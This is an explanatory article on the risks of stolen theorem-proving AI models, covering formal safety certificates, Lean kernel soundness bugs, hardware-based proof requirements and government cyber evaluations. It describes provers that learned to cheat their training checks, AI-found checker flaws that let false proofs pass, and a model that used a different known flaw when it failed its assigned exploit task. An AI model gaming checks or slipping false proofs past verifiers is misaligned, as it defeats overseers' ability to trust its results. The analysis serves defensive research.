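# Theft and misuse of theorem-proving AI models built for safety proofs

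## What a theorem-proving model does and why its proofs can be checked

A theorem-proving AI model is a neural network that searches for formal proofs. A formal proof is an argument in an exact logical language, where every step follows by a fixed rule from an axiom or an earlier step. Mathematicians use these models on open problems, and software engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification. Some AI safety researchers want to describe parts of the physical world in the same exact language. They would then prove, before turning on an AI system that runs a power grid or a medical device, that it will keep the risk of harm below an agreed limit.

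The approach is attractive mainly because anyone can check the resulting proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. But a model that can write such proofs might also be useful to attackers, weapons designers and rival AI developers. Someone who steals it gains the ability to find new results, which is worth far more than the existing proofs.

### Finding and checking

Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another, leaving out steps that a colleague can fill in. Occasionally a missing step turns out to be false. A formal proof includes every step, which makes it tedious for people but easy for computers. The best-known recent AI results use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Its use soon spread to mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small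 section of Lean's code, called the kernel, works from basic logical axioms to confirm that the argument has no gaps.

The work therefore splits between two programs. The prover is a large statistical AI model that looks for a proof, and most of what it tries may fail. The proof checker is a small conventional program that accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from the stated rules.

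Factoring a number shows why this split works. One way to factor 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn, which succeeds at the twenty-third prime, 83. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both methods give 83 × 97, and anyone can check that answer with one multiplication, even if the factors came from a lucky guess or a known liar.

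A formal proof is much harder to find than to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a needle in a haystack, and puts the size of an adequate checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to understand that code, but not the proof or the model that found it.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, a Lean library of 17 million lines, with the company's model Claude. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the mathematical library on which the proof depends, certified it as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*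 (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could do nothing. They were thus able to certify the proof within a day even while handling it as if it might have come from an enemy. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument.

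The checker also helps train the prover. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a loop in which one model translates the mathematical literature from ordinary language into formal statements and a second model, the prover, tries to prove them. The checker marks the attempts, so no human has to, and the proofs it accepts become training data for the prover's next round.

### The same search, pointed at encryption

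RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977 still used for digital certificates and signatures, relies on the same principle as the 8051 example, with much larger numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* explains that in RSA-2048 the product is a public number of about 617 digits, and anyone who recovers its two prime factors can compute the private key. A finder that could easily factor such a number could read messages and forge signatures that RSA is supposed to protect.

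The easy check helps a thief. Someone who steals a factoring program can confirm its answers by multiplying, just as its owner can, even with no reason to trust the program.

No one has publicly factored an RSA-2048 key, which has 617 digits. The largest number factored from the old RSA Factoring Challenge has 260. Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, found its factors on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the work took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, which cost roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the software, but it used an old algorithm whose running time rises steeply with the length of the number, so the record does not make factoring a 617-digit number feasible. A laptop can check Lu's answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

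Rumours in November 2026 went further and claimed that one or more AI laboratories had found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. ilSoftware.it found no public demonstration on RSA-2048 and cautioned that even a true theorem about an attack can be harmless in practice. If the algorithm needs n¹⁰ operations for a number of n bits, factoring a 2048-bit number takes about 1.3 × 10³³ operations. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 41 million years.

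Factoring is only an example, and skill at writing Lean proofs does not automatically bring skill at factoring. But proving and factoring both involve searching for something rare that a quick test can recognise, and so does much of what attackers want to do.

A closer case came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two American encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm that in theory solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks, and Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it could not extend the result into a practical threat. Anthropic released machine-checked proofs of the theoretical attack along with the papers.

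### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a proof could make an AI system safe. Their framework, which they call guaranteed-safe AI, has three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain its authors are about those effects. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can show that a controller never sends a signal above a certain strength, but not that nobody gets hurt.

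The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. Writing one can be routine for a narrow task but is very hard for a general assistant, because someone would have to define "harmful advice" in a form that a computer can evaluate.

The verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Ideally this is a proof certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that a simple program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through various kinds of testing to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They count only the top three levels as strong. A machine-checkable proof that no human could follow is level 9, and they think that is enough.

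In one small example, a language model translates a program from C, an old language in which memory errors are common, into the newer language Rust. The specification requires that the new program behave like the old one and lack certain classes of security hole. The world model sets out which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier has to show that the translation meets the specification under those assumptions.

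The guarantee holds if the verifier and the world model establish that the AI system's output meets the specification. It does not depend on how the system was made, so the system can be a black box. The same is true in the factoring example, at a much smaller scale.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The most detailed plan for combining the three parts came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of an ARIA programme, described a "gatekeeper", a workflow that allows an AI system to be deployed only with a checked safety certificate.

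It begins with experts and AI assistants writing the world model and the specification together. The assistants read scientific papers and data and propose changes, and human auditors review each change much as programmers review code. The thesis gives a sample specification, which in simplified notation reads:

Pr[ for some person v: v is harmed if the AI controller acts, and v is unharmed if it does nothing ] < 10⁻⁴

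The formula compares two runs of the world model under the same unknown circumstances, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. It counts only harm that occurs in the first run but not in the second, and the probability that anyone suffers such harm must stay below one in ten thousand.

Next, training produces the controller and shapes it so that proofs about it are easier to find. The prover then looks for a certificate that the bound holds for every starting condition in an agreed set, whereas a test would check only a sample of them.

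Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example of such a certificate for a physical system. This function assigns a number to each state of the system, rather like energy, and the number falls along every path the system can take until it comes to rest. If such a function exists, the system is stable. For example, if a quantity x decays according to dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² works, because its rate of change is 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at x = 0. Nobody could write the function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but another neural network may be able to learn it, and checking the result still takes far less work than finding it.

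The certificate then goes to the proof checker, which in this plan has itself been formally verified. If the checker accepts the certificate, the operators may deploy the controller. If the system fails its specification, the verifier may return a counterexample, a situation in which the controller breaks the rules. The developers then use it to retrain the controller and try again.

The plan's workflow diagram limits the modelling assistants to roughly human level, because people have to audit what the assistants write, but it allows strongly superhuman AI elsewhere. ARIA no longer builds the programme around this workflow, though Ammann still has AI do the search and a small, trusted checker verify the result.

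### What provers can do in late 2026

Theorem-proving models are already very strong in pure mathematics. Besides the Riemann proof, there is OpenAI's solution of 8 September to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which also came with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the Lean version does not match the written paper, although the researcher who led the comparison thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. Strong provers also exist outside the big laboratories. In July the French company Mistral released Leanstral 1.5, which anyone may download. By Mistral's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, it solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, and found five previously unknown bugs in a scan of 57 public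 code repositories.

Formally verified software components have withstood sustained attack by professional testers, in one case aboard a manned helicopter, but Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI provers may well change that for software. But safety proofs involving a power grid or a human body also require a model of it, which the mathematical results above did not, and a prover cannot make up for a model that nobody knows how to write.

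### Why theft matters

A strong prover is dual-use, meaning that it can serve protective or civil purposes but can also be used to cause harm. The five bugs in Mistral's test are a modest example, since a program's maintainer can fix a bug once it is known, but an intruder may exploit it.

A thief would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the owner's rules or monitoring, and can train it further. Lean is free, so they could also use it to check the model's new proof attempts.

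How much harm this does depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the baseline as search engines and textbooks. By late 2026 it also has to include provers that anyone can download, so a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the free ones. That advantage could be small, or it could be as large as the gap between solving competition problems and resolving the Riemann hypothesis.

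Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a prover could do near-expert verification work without raising significant safety concerns if it interacts only with a formal proof system and trains only on mathematics and computer science. Such a model would know little about the outside world and have few means of seeking power in it. This argument is plausible for what the model would do on its own but much weaker for what a person could do with a copy, because cryptography and software exploitation draw on mathematics and computer science, and a thief can retrain the model on anything else. In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple wrote that the programme's machine-learning work, if successful, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse", and he asked for strict security around it.

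A certificate for the grid controller gives no information about the model that found it. It is therefore unclear how much the checked output is worth if someone can steal that model or use it to cause harm.

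## Separating what a proof guarantees from what the model could do in other hands

A prover and its certificates need separate descriptions. Take a water tank with an automatic inlet valve, whose controller has a checked safety certificate. Someone who has to decide whether to build or release the prover that found the certificate could write two statements:

> The proof guarantees that controller version 4.2 keeps the water level at or below 9 m if the water rises by at most 1 m an hour and the valve closes within an hour of the order to close.

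> Someone with the prover's weights can misuse them by running the prover without the proof checker or the owner's rules, to do the following things that they could not do with freely available provers: ...

The guarantee covers one system under one world model, so the engineers need a new proof if they install version 4.3. The misuse statement is about the prover and whoever runs it, and it would be the same if the tank did not exist. A proof checker can confirm the guarantee, but filling in the blank in the misuse statement requires testing what people can do with the prover.

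The statement "This model's outputs are formally verified" describes the owner's workflow, in which a separate program checks each proof before anyone acts on it. It is easily mistaken for a statement about the model itself. The weights do not include the checking program, so a thief can use the model without it.

### What a theft changes

A proof is valid if every step follows from the rules, so the tank's certificate is as good after the model is stolen as it was before, and anyone who doubts it can run the checker again. Signatures are different because they depend on a secret. If a thief copies a company's signing key, nobody can trust new signatures made with it, because the thief could have made them.

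For the same reason, no certificate limits what a thief can do with the model. The tank's certificate describes how a valve controller behaves. However many controllers the owner proves safe, the stolen copy keeps all its abilities.

A theft can still make the tank less safe, because the thief can use the prover to look for ways of breaking the assumptions.

### The tank and its assumptions

The tank overflows at 10 m, and the controller orders the inlet valve to close when the level reaches 8 m. The world model assumes that the water rises by at most 1 m an hour and that the valve closes within an hour of the order. The level can therefore rise by at most another metre:

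highest level ≤ 8 m + (1 m per hour × 1 hour) = 9 m

Now suppose an attacker tampers with the valve so that it takes three hours to close. The level can then reach 8 + 3 = 11 m, which is over the rim. The proof is still correct, because it showed that the level stays at or below 9 m if the assumptions hold, and the attacker has made one of them false.

The tank has 2 m of room above the 8 m mark, so it overflows if the rate of rise multiplied by the valve's closing time exceeds 2 m. At the assumed rate of 1 m an hour, an attacker would have to make the valve take more than two hours to close. An attacker who can influence both the rate and the closing time needs to change each one less, since 1.5 m an hour for an hour and a half gives 2.25 m. The guarantee also assumes, without stating it, that the level sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads 1 m low, half the room is gone before the controller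 tells the valve to close.

An attacker can therefore learn from a published world model which assumptions to break, and often by how much. Defenders can use the same information to decide where to put alarms and backup valves, and outside experts can correct the model only if they can read it. For a tank, anyone can search for the assumptions to break by hand. A power grid's model might contain thousands of assumptions, so a strong prover would help. A thief could use it to run the gatekeeper workflow's search for counterexamples with the assumptions loosened.

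Adding probabilities to the model does not remove the problem. Suppose the model treats slow closure as a random fault that happens once in 100,000 closures. The certificate may then correctly bound the risk of overflow at one in 100,000 per closure, but an attacker who can cause the fault can trigger it whenever he chooses.

It is better to include the attacker in the model. If the engineers assume the valve can take up to three hours to close, the controller has to order closure at 7 m to stay within 10 m, or at 6 m to keep the old 1 m margin. This reduces usable storage by up to 2 m, and the new certificate still doesn't cover an attacker who jams the valve open permanently.

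Verified software has the same weakness. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes bugs in lean-zip, a file-compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. Automated testing with malformed files found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumed was correct. It also found that the program's archive reader used a size written in the file without checking it, so a malicious file could crash the program. Ordinary proofs about software also assume that the chip works correctly. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption by reading certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents.

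### Misstated theorems and hidden axioms

In the tank example the proof was correct. A prover could also produce something that passes for a proof without being one. A thief might want this to sell a product with a false safety certificate. A prover can also learn to do this in training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that learned to cheat because its training check let it edit too much of the material around the theorem. Its developers tightened the check and resumed training from an earlier point, and the cheating largely stopped.

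*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

The simplest trick is to prove the wrong statement. An engineer might specify that the headroom in the tank, 10 minus the level, must never fall below zero, and write the level as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 11 is 0. The specification is therefore true even when the tank is overflowing, and any prover can prove it for any controller. Contradictory assumptions are just as bad. If the model of the tank includes one assumption that the water rises by at most 1 m an hour and another that it rises by at least 2 m, no situation satisfies both, so every statement about the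 tank follows from them, including that it never overflows.

Such mistakes are common even when nobody intends them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited about 10,000 Lean problems from five collections that researchers use to score provers, and from variants of those collections. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases produced a machine-checked demonstration of a fault, such as a false theorem or assumptions that nothing could satisfy. The figures do not give an error rate, because many of the other warnings may be harmless and the variants overlap. Test problems also differ from safety specifications, but they are short and public. A specification for a power grid would be much longer and have fewer readers, so its mistakes may be harder to catch.

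A hidden axiom is easier to catch. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, a statement that it then accepts without proof. A dishonest supplier could declare "The valve closes instantly", for example. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and an ordinary proof should use at most three standard ones. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a case in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced what looked like a normal proof by induction, and an old version of Lean compiled it. An axiom check revealed that the central step had no proof. A bug had let Lean fill the gap without warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the bug affected at least three of the proofs that DeepSeek had claimed for its model.

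The strongest routine defence is comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the prover supplies its proof in a separate, untrusted one. Comparator builds the untrusted file in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It then replays the proof through Lean's kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. This stops a prover from substituting a different theorem, but it can't check whether the person stated the right theorem, so people still have to read the statement and every definition it uses.

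### Errors in the checker itself

Comparator also relies on the kernel. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system for proving cryptographic software correct. In May, Klaus and his colleagues wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. That is true only if the kernel has no flaw that a prover can find, and people and AI models found several flaws that summer. Nothing suggests that the paper's own proofs are wrong.

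On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who helped to write a rival proof checker, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have long believed this but have not been able to prove it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and the axiom listing showed nothing unusual. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to a missing check in the kernel and showed that the same gap allowed a proof of any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the trick worked even through comparator.

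In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used a flaw in Lean's kernel to "prove" that 0 = 1. He warned that anyone relying on Lean for safety or security certification should recheck existing proofs with a repaired kernel. A genuine proof will normally pass again, so rechecking is tedious rather than disastrous. The concern is with proofs that came from an untrusted source before the flaw was fixed.

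The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote independently. Brossard took this to show that a second checker had not been enough. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was more hopeful in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof had needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the kernel flaw was reported, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. De Moura's point seems right, but the defence then depends on everyone updating promptly. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura also expected more cases, saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI models are so good at exploiting such bugs.

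According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another kernel flaw in August that he had found with the company's unreleased models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that used it. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on a different flaw, which the Lean team believes a third checker, lean4lean, does not share. Lean4lean did have the flaw behind the Collatz disproof, because its programmers had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel. None of the three was reliable by itself, and two checkers that derive from the same code are less independent than they seem.

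Some false proofs avoid the kernel's logic altogether. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the theorem with Lean's marks of approval beside it. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company had found a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text.

Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found them in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, a long-established rival. Reports of bugs in Lean became frequent around the time strong AI models began looking for them. In December 2025, Rute (2025) called for better defences in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, but still described this kind of exploit as rare.

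In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max thinks one will, because training on a checkable reward regularly produces models that cheat, and the same training could teach them to hide it. Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will spot a false proof because it has to contain something odd, and they can examine the exported data from many angles without running the attacker's code. For instance, Lean immediately rejects the malformed definition behind the Collatz disproof when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

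Thomas's argument is the stronger one for short proofs and for proofs that attract many readers. He concedes that a small trick inside a huge proof is a different case. The Riemann proof was huge, but it got the whole field's attention. A certificate for one version of one valve controller will get very little attention, so its safety depends much more on automatic checks.

Those checks are improving. Lean's developers have added defensive checks to the kernel, and the public Lean Kernel Arena (*Round in progress*) tests many checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. Other programmers are trying to prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported such proofs for parts of the kernel, and two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have complete correctness proofs. Anyone accepting certificates from an untrusted prover can take the same precautions as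 the Riemann proof's certifiers, and should also write the theorem statement themselves and repeat the checks whenever someone fixes a flaw.

### Machines that demand a proof

All of these defences protect only people who want to check a proof certificate. A thief who uses the stolen model to break into a bank's computers does not need one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making checks compulsory by building them into the machines a thief would have to use.

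Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that it will obey certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running it. They extend this to hardware. AI chips would run only programs with a suitable proof, DNA synthesis machines would make nothing without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. Chip factories would have to follow similar rules. The hardware would thus block someone planning a biological attack at every stage.

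Theft was part of their reason, and they point out that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. If every powerful chip required a proof, a thief could copy the weights but would have nothing to run them on.

They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. For example, without the assumption about closing time, nobody can prove that the tank won't overflow, and it can overflow. But the argument applies only to a system that the model describes completely. If the model leaves something out, the system can be dangerous even when a proof exists. The blog Bayesian Investor adds that people will probably ask for properties that don't quite match what they need.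 If they ask for too much, the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

A more basic difficulty is that the prover is itself a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider such networks too messy to verify easily. They expect the programs that eventually run on these chips to be mostly conventional software, with the useful knowledge extracted from a network and rewritten as code. But someone has to train and run the network first, and Bayesian Investor objects that the rule seems to forbid this on the chips that the work requires. The rule would then keep both a thief and the owner from running the prover.

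One way around this, which Bayesian Investor also considers, is to prove something about the container instead of the network. The chip could run any prover, provided that nothing could leave except through a checker. That would be a real obstacle to a thief, but checking only whether a proof is valid would not be enough, because "this input gives an outsider control of that program" can be a valid theorem. The chip would also need a rule about which theorems may leave, and someone would have to write that rule formally.

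The proposal needs several other things that did not exist in 2023:

| What someone has to build | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| AI that can prove large programs correct | Much stronger than in 2023, but strong results in mathematics do not yet amount to routine proofs of whole systems |
| A checker that an attacker cannot fool | Lean's kernel failed several times in 2026; some checkers now have correctness proofs of their own |
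| A formal rule for each machine | Tegmark and Omohundro think "no access without valid credentials" is easy to write; they leave "don't harm humans" for later |
| Chips that resist physical tampering | In 2023 Apple and Intel already sold chips with protected areas for secrets; proof against every physical attack was an open problem |
| Sensors that an attacker cannot deceive | An open problem in 2023 |
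| A worldwide requirement to use all this | Ordinary computers still run AI models without asking for a proof |

Progress has been clearest in proof search, which also makes a stolen prover more valuable. The checker failures weaken one of the proposal's main claims. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AI could not fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is true of a consistent logic, but a chip would contain an implementation of the logic, and in July Lean's implementation accepted 0 = 1. A software team can publish a repair within hours. Replacing a flawed checker in millions of chips would take much longer if its designers had built it permanently into the hardware. If they had made it updatable, an attacker could try to subvert the updates.

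Some of their smaller ideas don't require anyone to understand the neural network or define harm. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received new digital tokens from a regulator or its owner, or it could work only in approved places. If a thief took the chips along with the weights, the issuer could make the chips useless by cutting off the tokens. But a thief who took only the weights could run them on older chips without the restriction, so even this version needs nearly all powerful chips to comply. Bayesian Investor gives the full proposal about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but finds it hard to see how that would happen.

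## Judging how useful the model would be for cyber attacks

A prover sometimes fails to show that a program is safe because the program is unsafe. The failed attempt may produce a counterexample of the kind developers use to repair systems in the gatekeeper workflow. But if the program is already running on other people's computers and an outsider can send it the input that breaks it, the same counterexample may work as an attack.

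Finding vulnerabilities is therefore an obvious use for a stolen prover. There is little direct evidence of how much a specialised prover would help, because almost all published cyber tests cover general-purpose AI models, which write emails and code as well as proofs.

### From a failed proof to an attack

Programmers were using logic to find bugs long before language models existed. In symbolic execution, a tool runs a program with letters in place of its inputs and records the conditions that lead to each part of the code. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit whole number x and crashes when 3x + 7 = 52. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so trying them in random order would take about 2.1 billion tries on average to trigger the crash. A symbolic tool passes the equation to a solver and gets x = 15 at once.

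A model checker works on a simplified model of a system and explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it returns the steps that lead there. Given the water tank from the previous section and a valve that may take three hours to close, it would report that the controller signals the valve to close at 8 m and the level then climbs to 11 m. That report would be useful both to an engineer fixing the tank and to a saboteur trying to flood the building.

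Academic researchers have also automated the construction of attacks. They describe a network protocol formally, specify which parts an attacker controls and what counts as a malfunction, and have a program construct an attacker that causes a malfunction. Similarly, when verification fails, most tools for verifying neural networks can return a specific input that violates the property being checked.

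The older tools struggle with large programs because each yes-or-no decision in the code can double the number of paths. With 40 independent decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion paths. A strong prover might find one argument that covers most of them, which would help whoever is running it.

Many failed proofs don't help an attacker, though. The prover may run out of time on a safe program, or it may find a counterexample that starts from a state the real program never enters. Even a genuine counterexample may only crash the program, without giving an outsider control of the computer.

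### Ruling out many attacks at once

Steve Omohundro, who wrote the provable-hardware proposal with Max Tegmark, argues that proof has a basic advantage over testing. Random testing tries possible attacks one at a time, while a prover can rule out a whole subset by showing that it is harmless, then search the rest, a method known as branch and bound. Omohundro also points out that an attacker looks for the odd input that breaks a program, such as one far longer than the programmer expected, no matter how rarely the program fails in ordinary use.

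Suppose a program accepts 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, and exactly one of them is bad. Random testing without repeats finds it after about 524,000 tests on average. A prover can instead split the inputs into halves and try to prove one half safe. If that fails, it tries the other half. It then discards the half it proved safe and splits the remaining half. After 20 halvings only the bad input is left, so the search takes at most 40 proof attempts.

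A proof attempt costs far more than a test, however. If it costs as much as 10,000 tests, the comparison looks like this:

| Possible inputs | Random testing, on average | Halving, at most | Cost of halving, in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 524,000 tests | 40 proof attempts | 400,000 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 537 million tests | 60 proof attempts | 600,000 |

The prover is barely worth using on the smaller program, but on the larger one it takes almost 900 times less work, because a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs adds only ten halvings.

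The calculation assumes that the prover can prove every safe half safe, which is a big idealisation. Suppose it can only handle blocks of 1,024 inputs. The smaller program has 1,024 such blocks, and the prover has to go through about half of them before it reaches the bad one. That takes as much work as about 5 million tests, ten times as much as random testing, and testing every input in each block would take less work. The prover's value to an attacker therefore depends heavily on how many inputs it can cover in one proof.

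Omohundro uses Gödel's completeness theorem to claim that every fully described safe system has a proof of its safety. But the theorem doesn't limit how long that proof is or how much work it takes to find. Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be large, and he recommends designing systems to be easier to verify.

The example also assumes that bad inputs are extremely rare. If a thousand of the million inputs were bad, random testing would find one after about a thousand tries, which take a tenth of the computation of a single proof attempt. Real testing tools find bad inputs even faster because they modify inputs that have already reached new parts of the program. A thief would therefore gain little from using a prover on carelessly written software, and would gain the most from using it on software that others have already tested thoroughly.

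### Why the search may favour defenders

A defender can gain even more from a prover than an attacker, who needs to find only one flaw. The defender has to rule out every flaw, and for most programs only a proof can do that. If the program with a billion inputs has no bad one, a single proof can show this with as much computing as 10,000 tests, while a tester would have to try every input to be equally sure.

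Omohundro thinks defenders can also spread the benefit more widely than attackers can. A proof about a general design applies to every product built to that design. Engineers can use a verified component, such as a program that reads a file format, in many larger systems without proving it correct again. An attacker's discovery usually works only against certain versions of one program, and only until someone repairs them.

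A proof can exclude attacks that its writer never thought of. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the example of code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run his own instructions. Suppose engineers prove that a program always returns its input list in sorted order. If an attacker could inject code, he could make the program return an unsorted list, which would contradict the proof. Code injection must therefore be impossible in the verified program, even though its specification does not mention attackers. The argument works for any specification that forbids at least one behaviour the attacker could program.

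This argument is strong within the limits of the model. It does not cover a flaw in supporting code that the proof assumed was correct, which is what testers found in the verified file-compression program. It also does not cover a secret that leaks through something the specification leaves out, such as the program's running time.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because most software in use has not been verified and replacing it will take years. Verified software has held up well against professional attackers, but someone who stole a strong prover tomorrow could start using it against unverified software the same day. Omohundro himself worried about this. He was glad that so few people had the great skill needed for the most sophisticated attacks, but he asked how long it would be before teenagers could download AI systems with that skill.

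### What general-purpose models can do

Some of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gives them narrow tasks that each test particular skills, and longer exercises in simulated networks.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks, including cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and finding vulnerabilities. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to solve one reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours.

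The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system a safety certificate might cover.

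In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the equipment.

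The caution was sensible. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Owners who test one checkpoint and then continue training may therefore be guarding a considerably more dangerous model than the one they tested.

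The ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* concludes that whether the models could attack well-defended systems remains an open question. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and expects the models to do better with more. A thief who runs a model on his own machines can use as many tokens as he can afford.

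On 1 September, OpenAI classed its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

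Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, against 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits, so a fairer comparison puts Astra's score at about three and a half times Sol's. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

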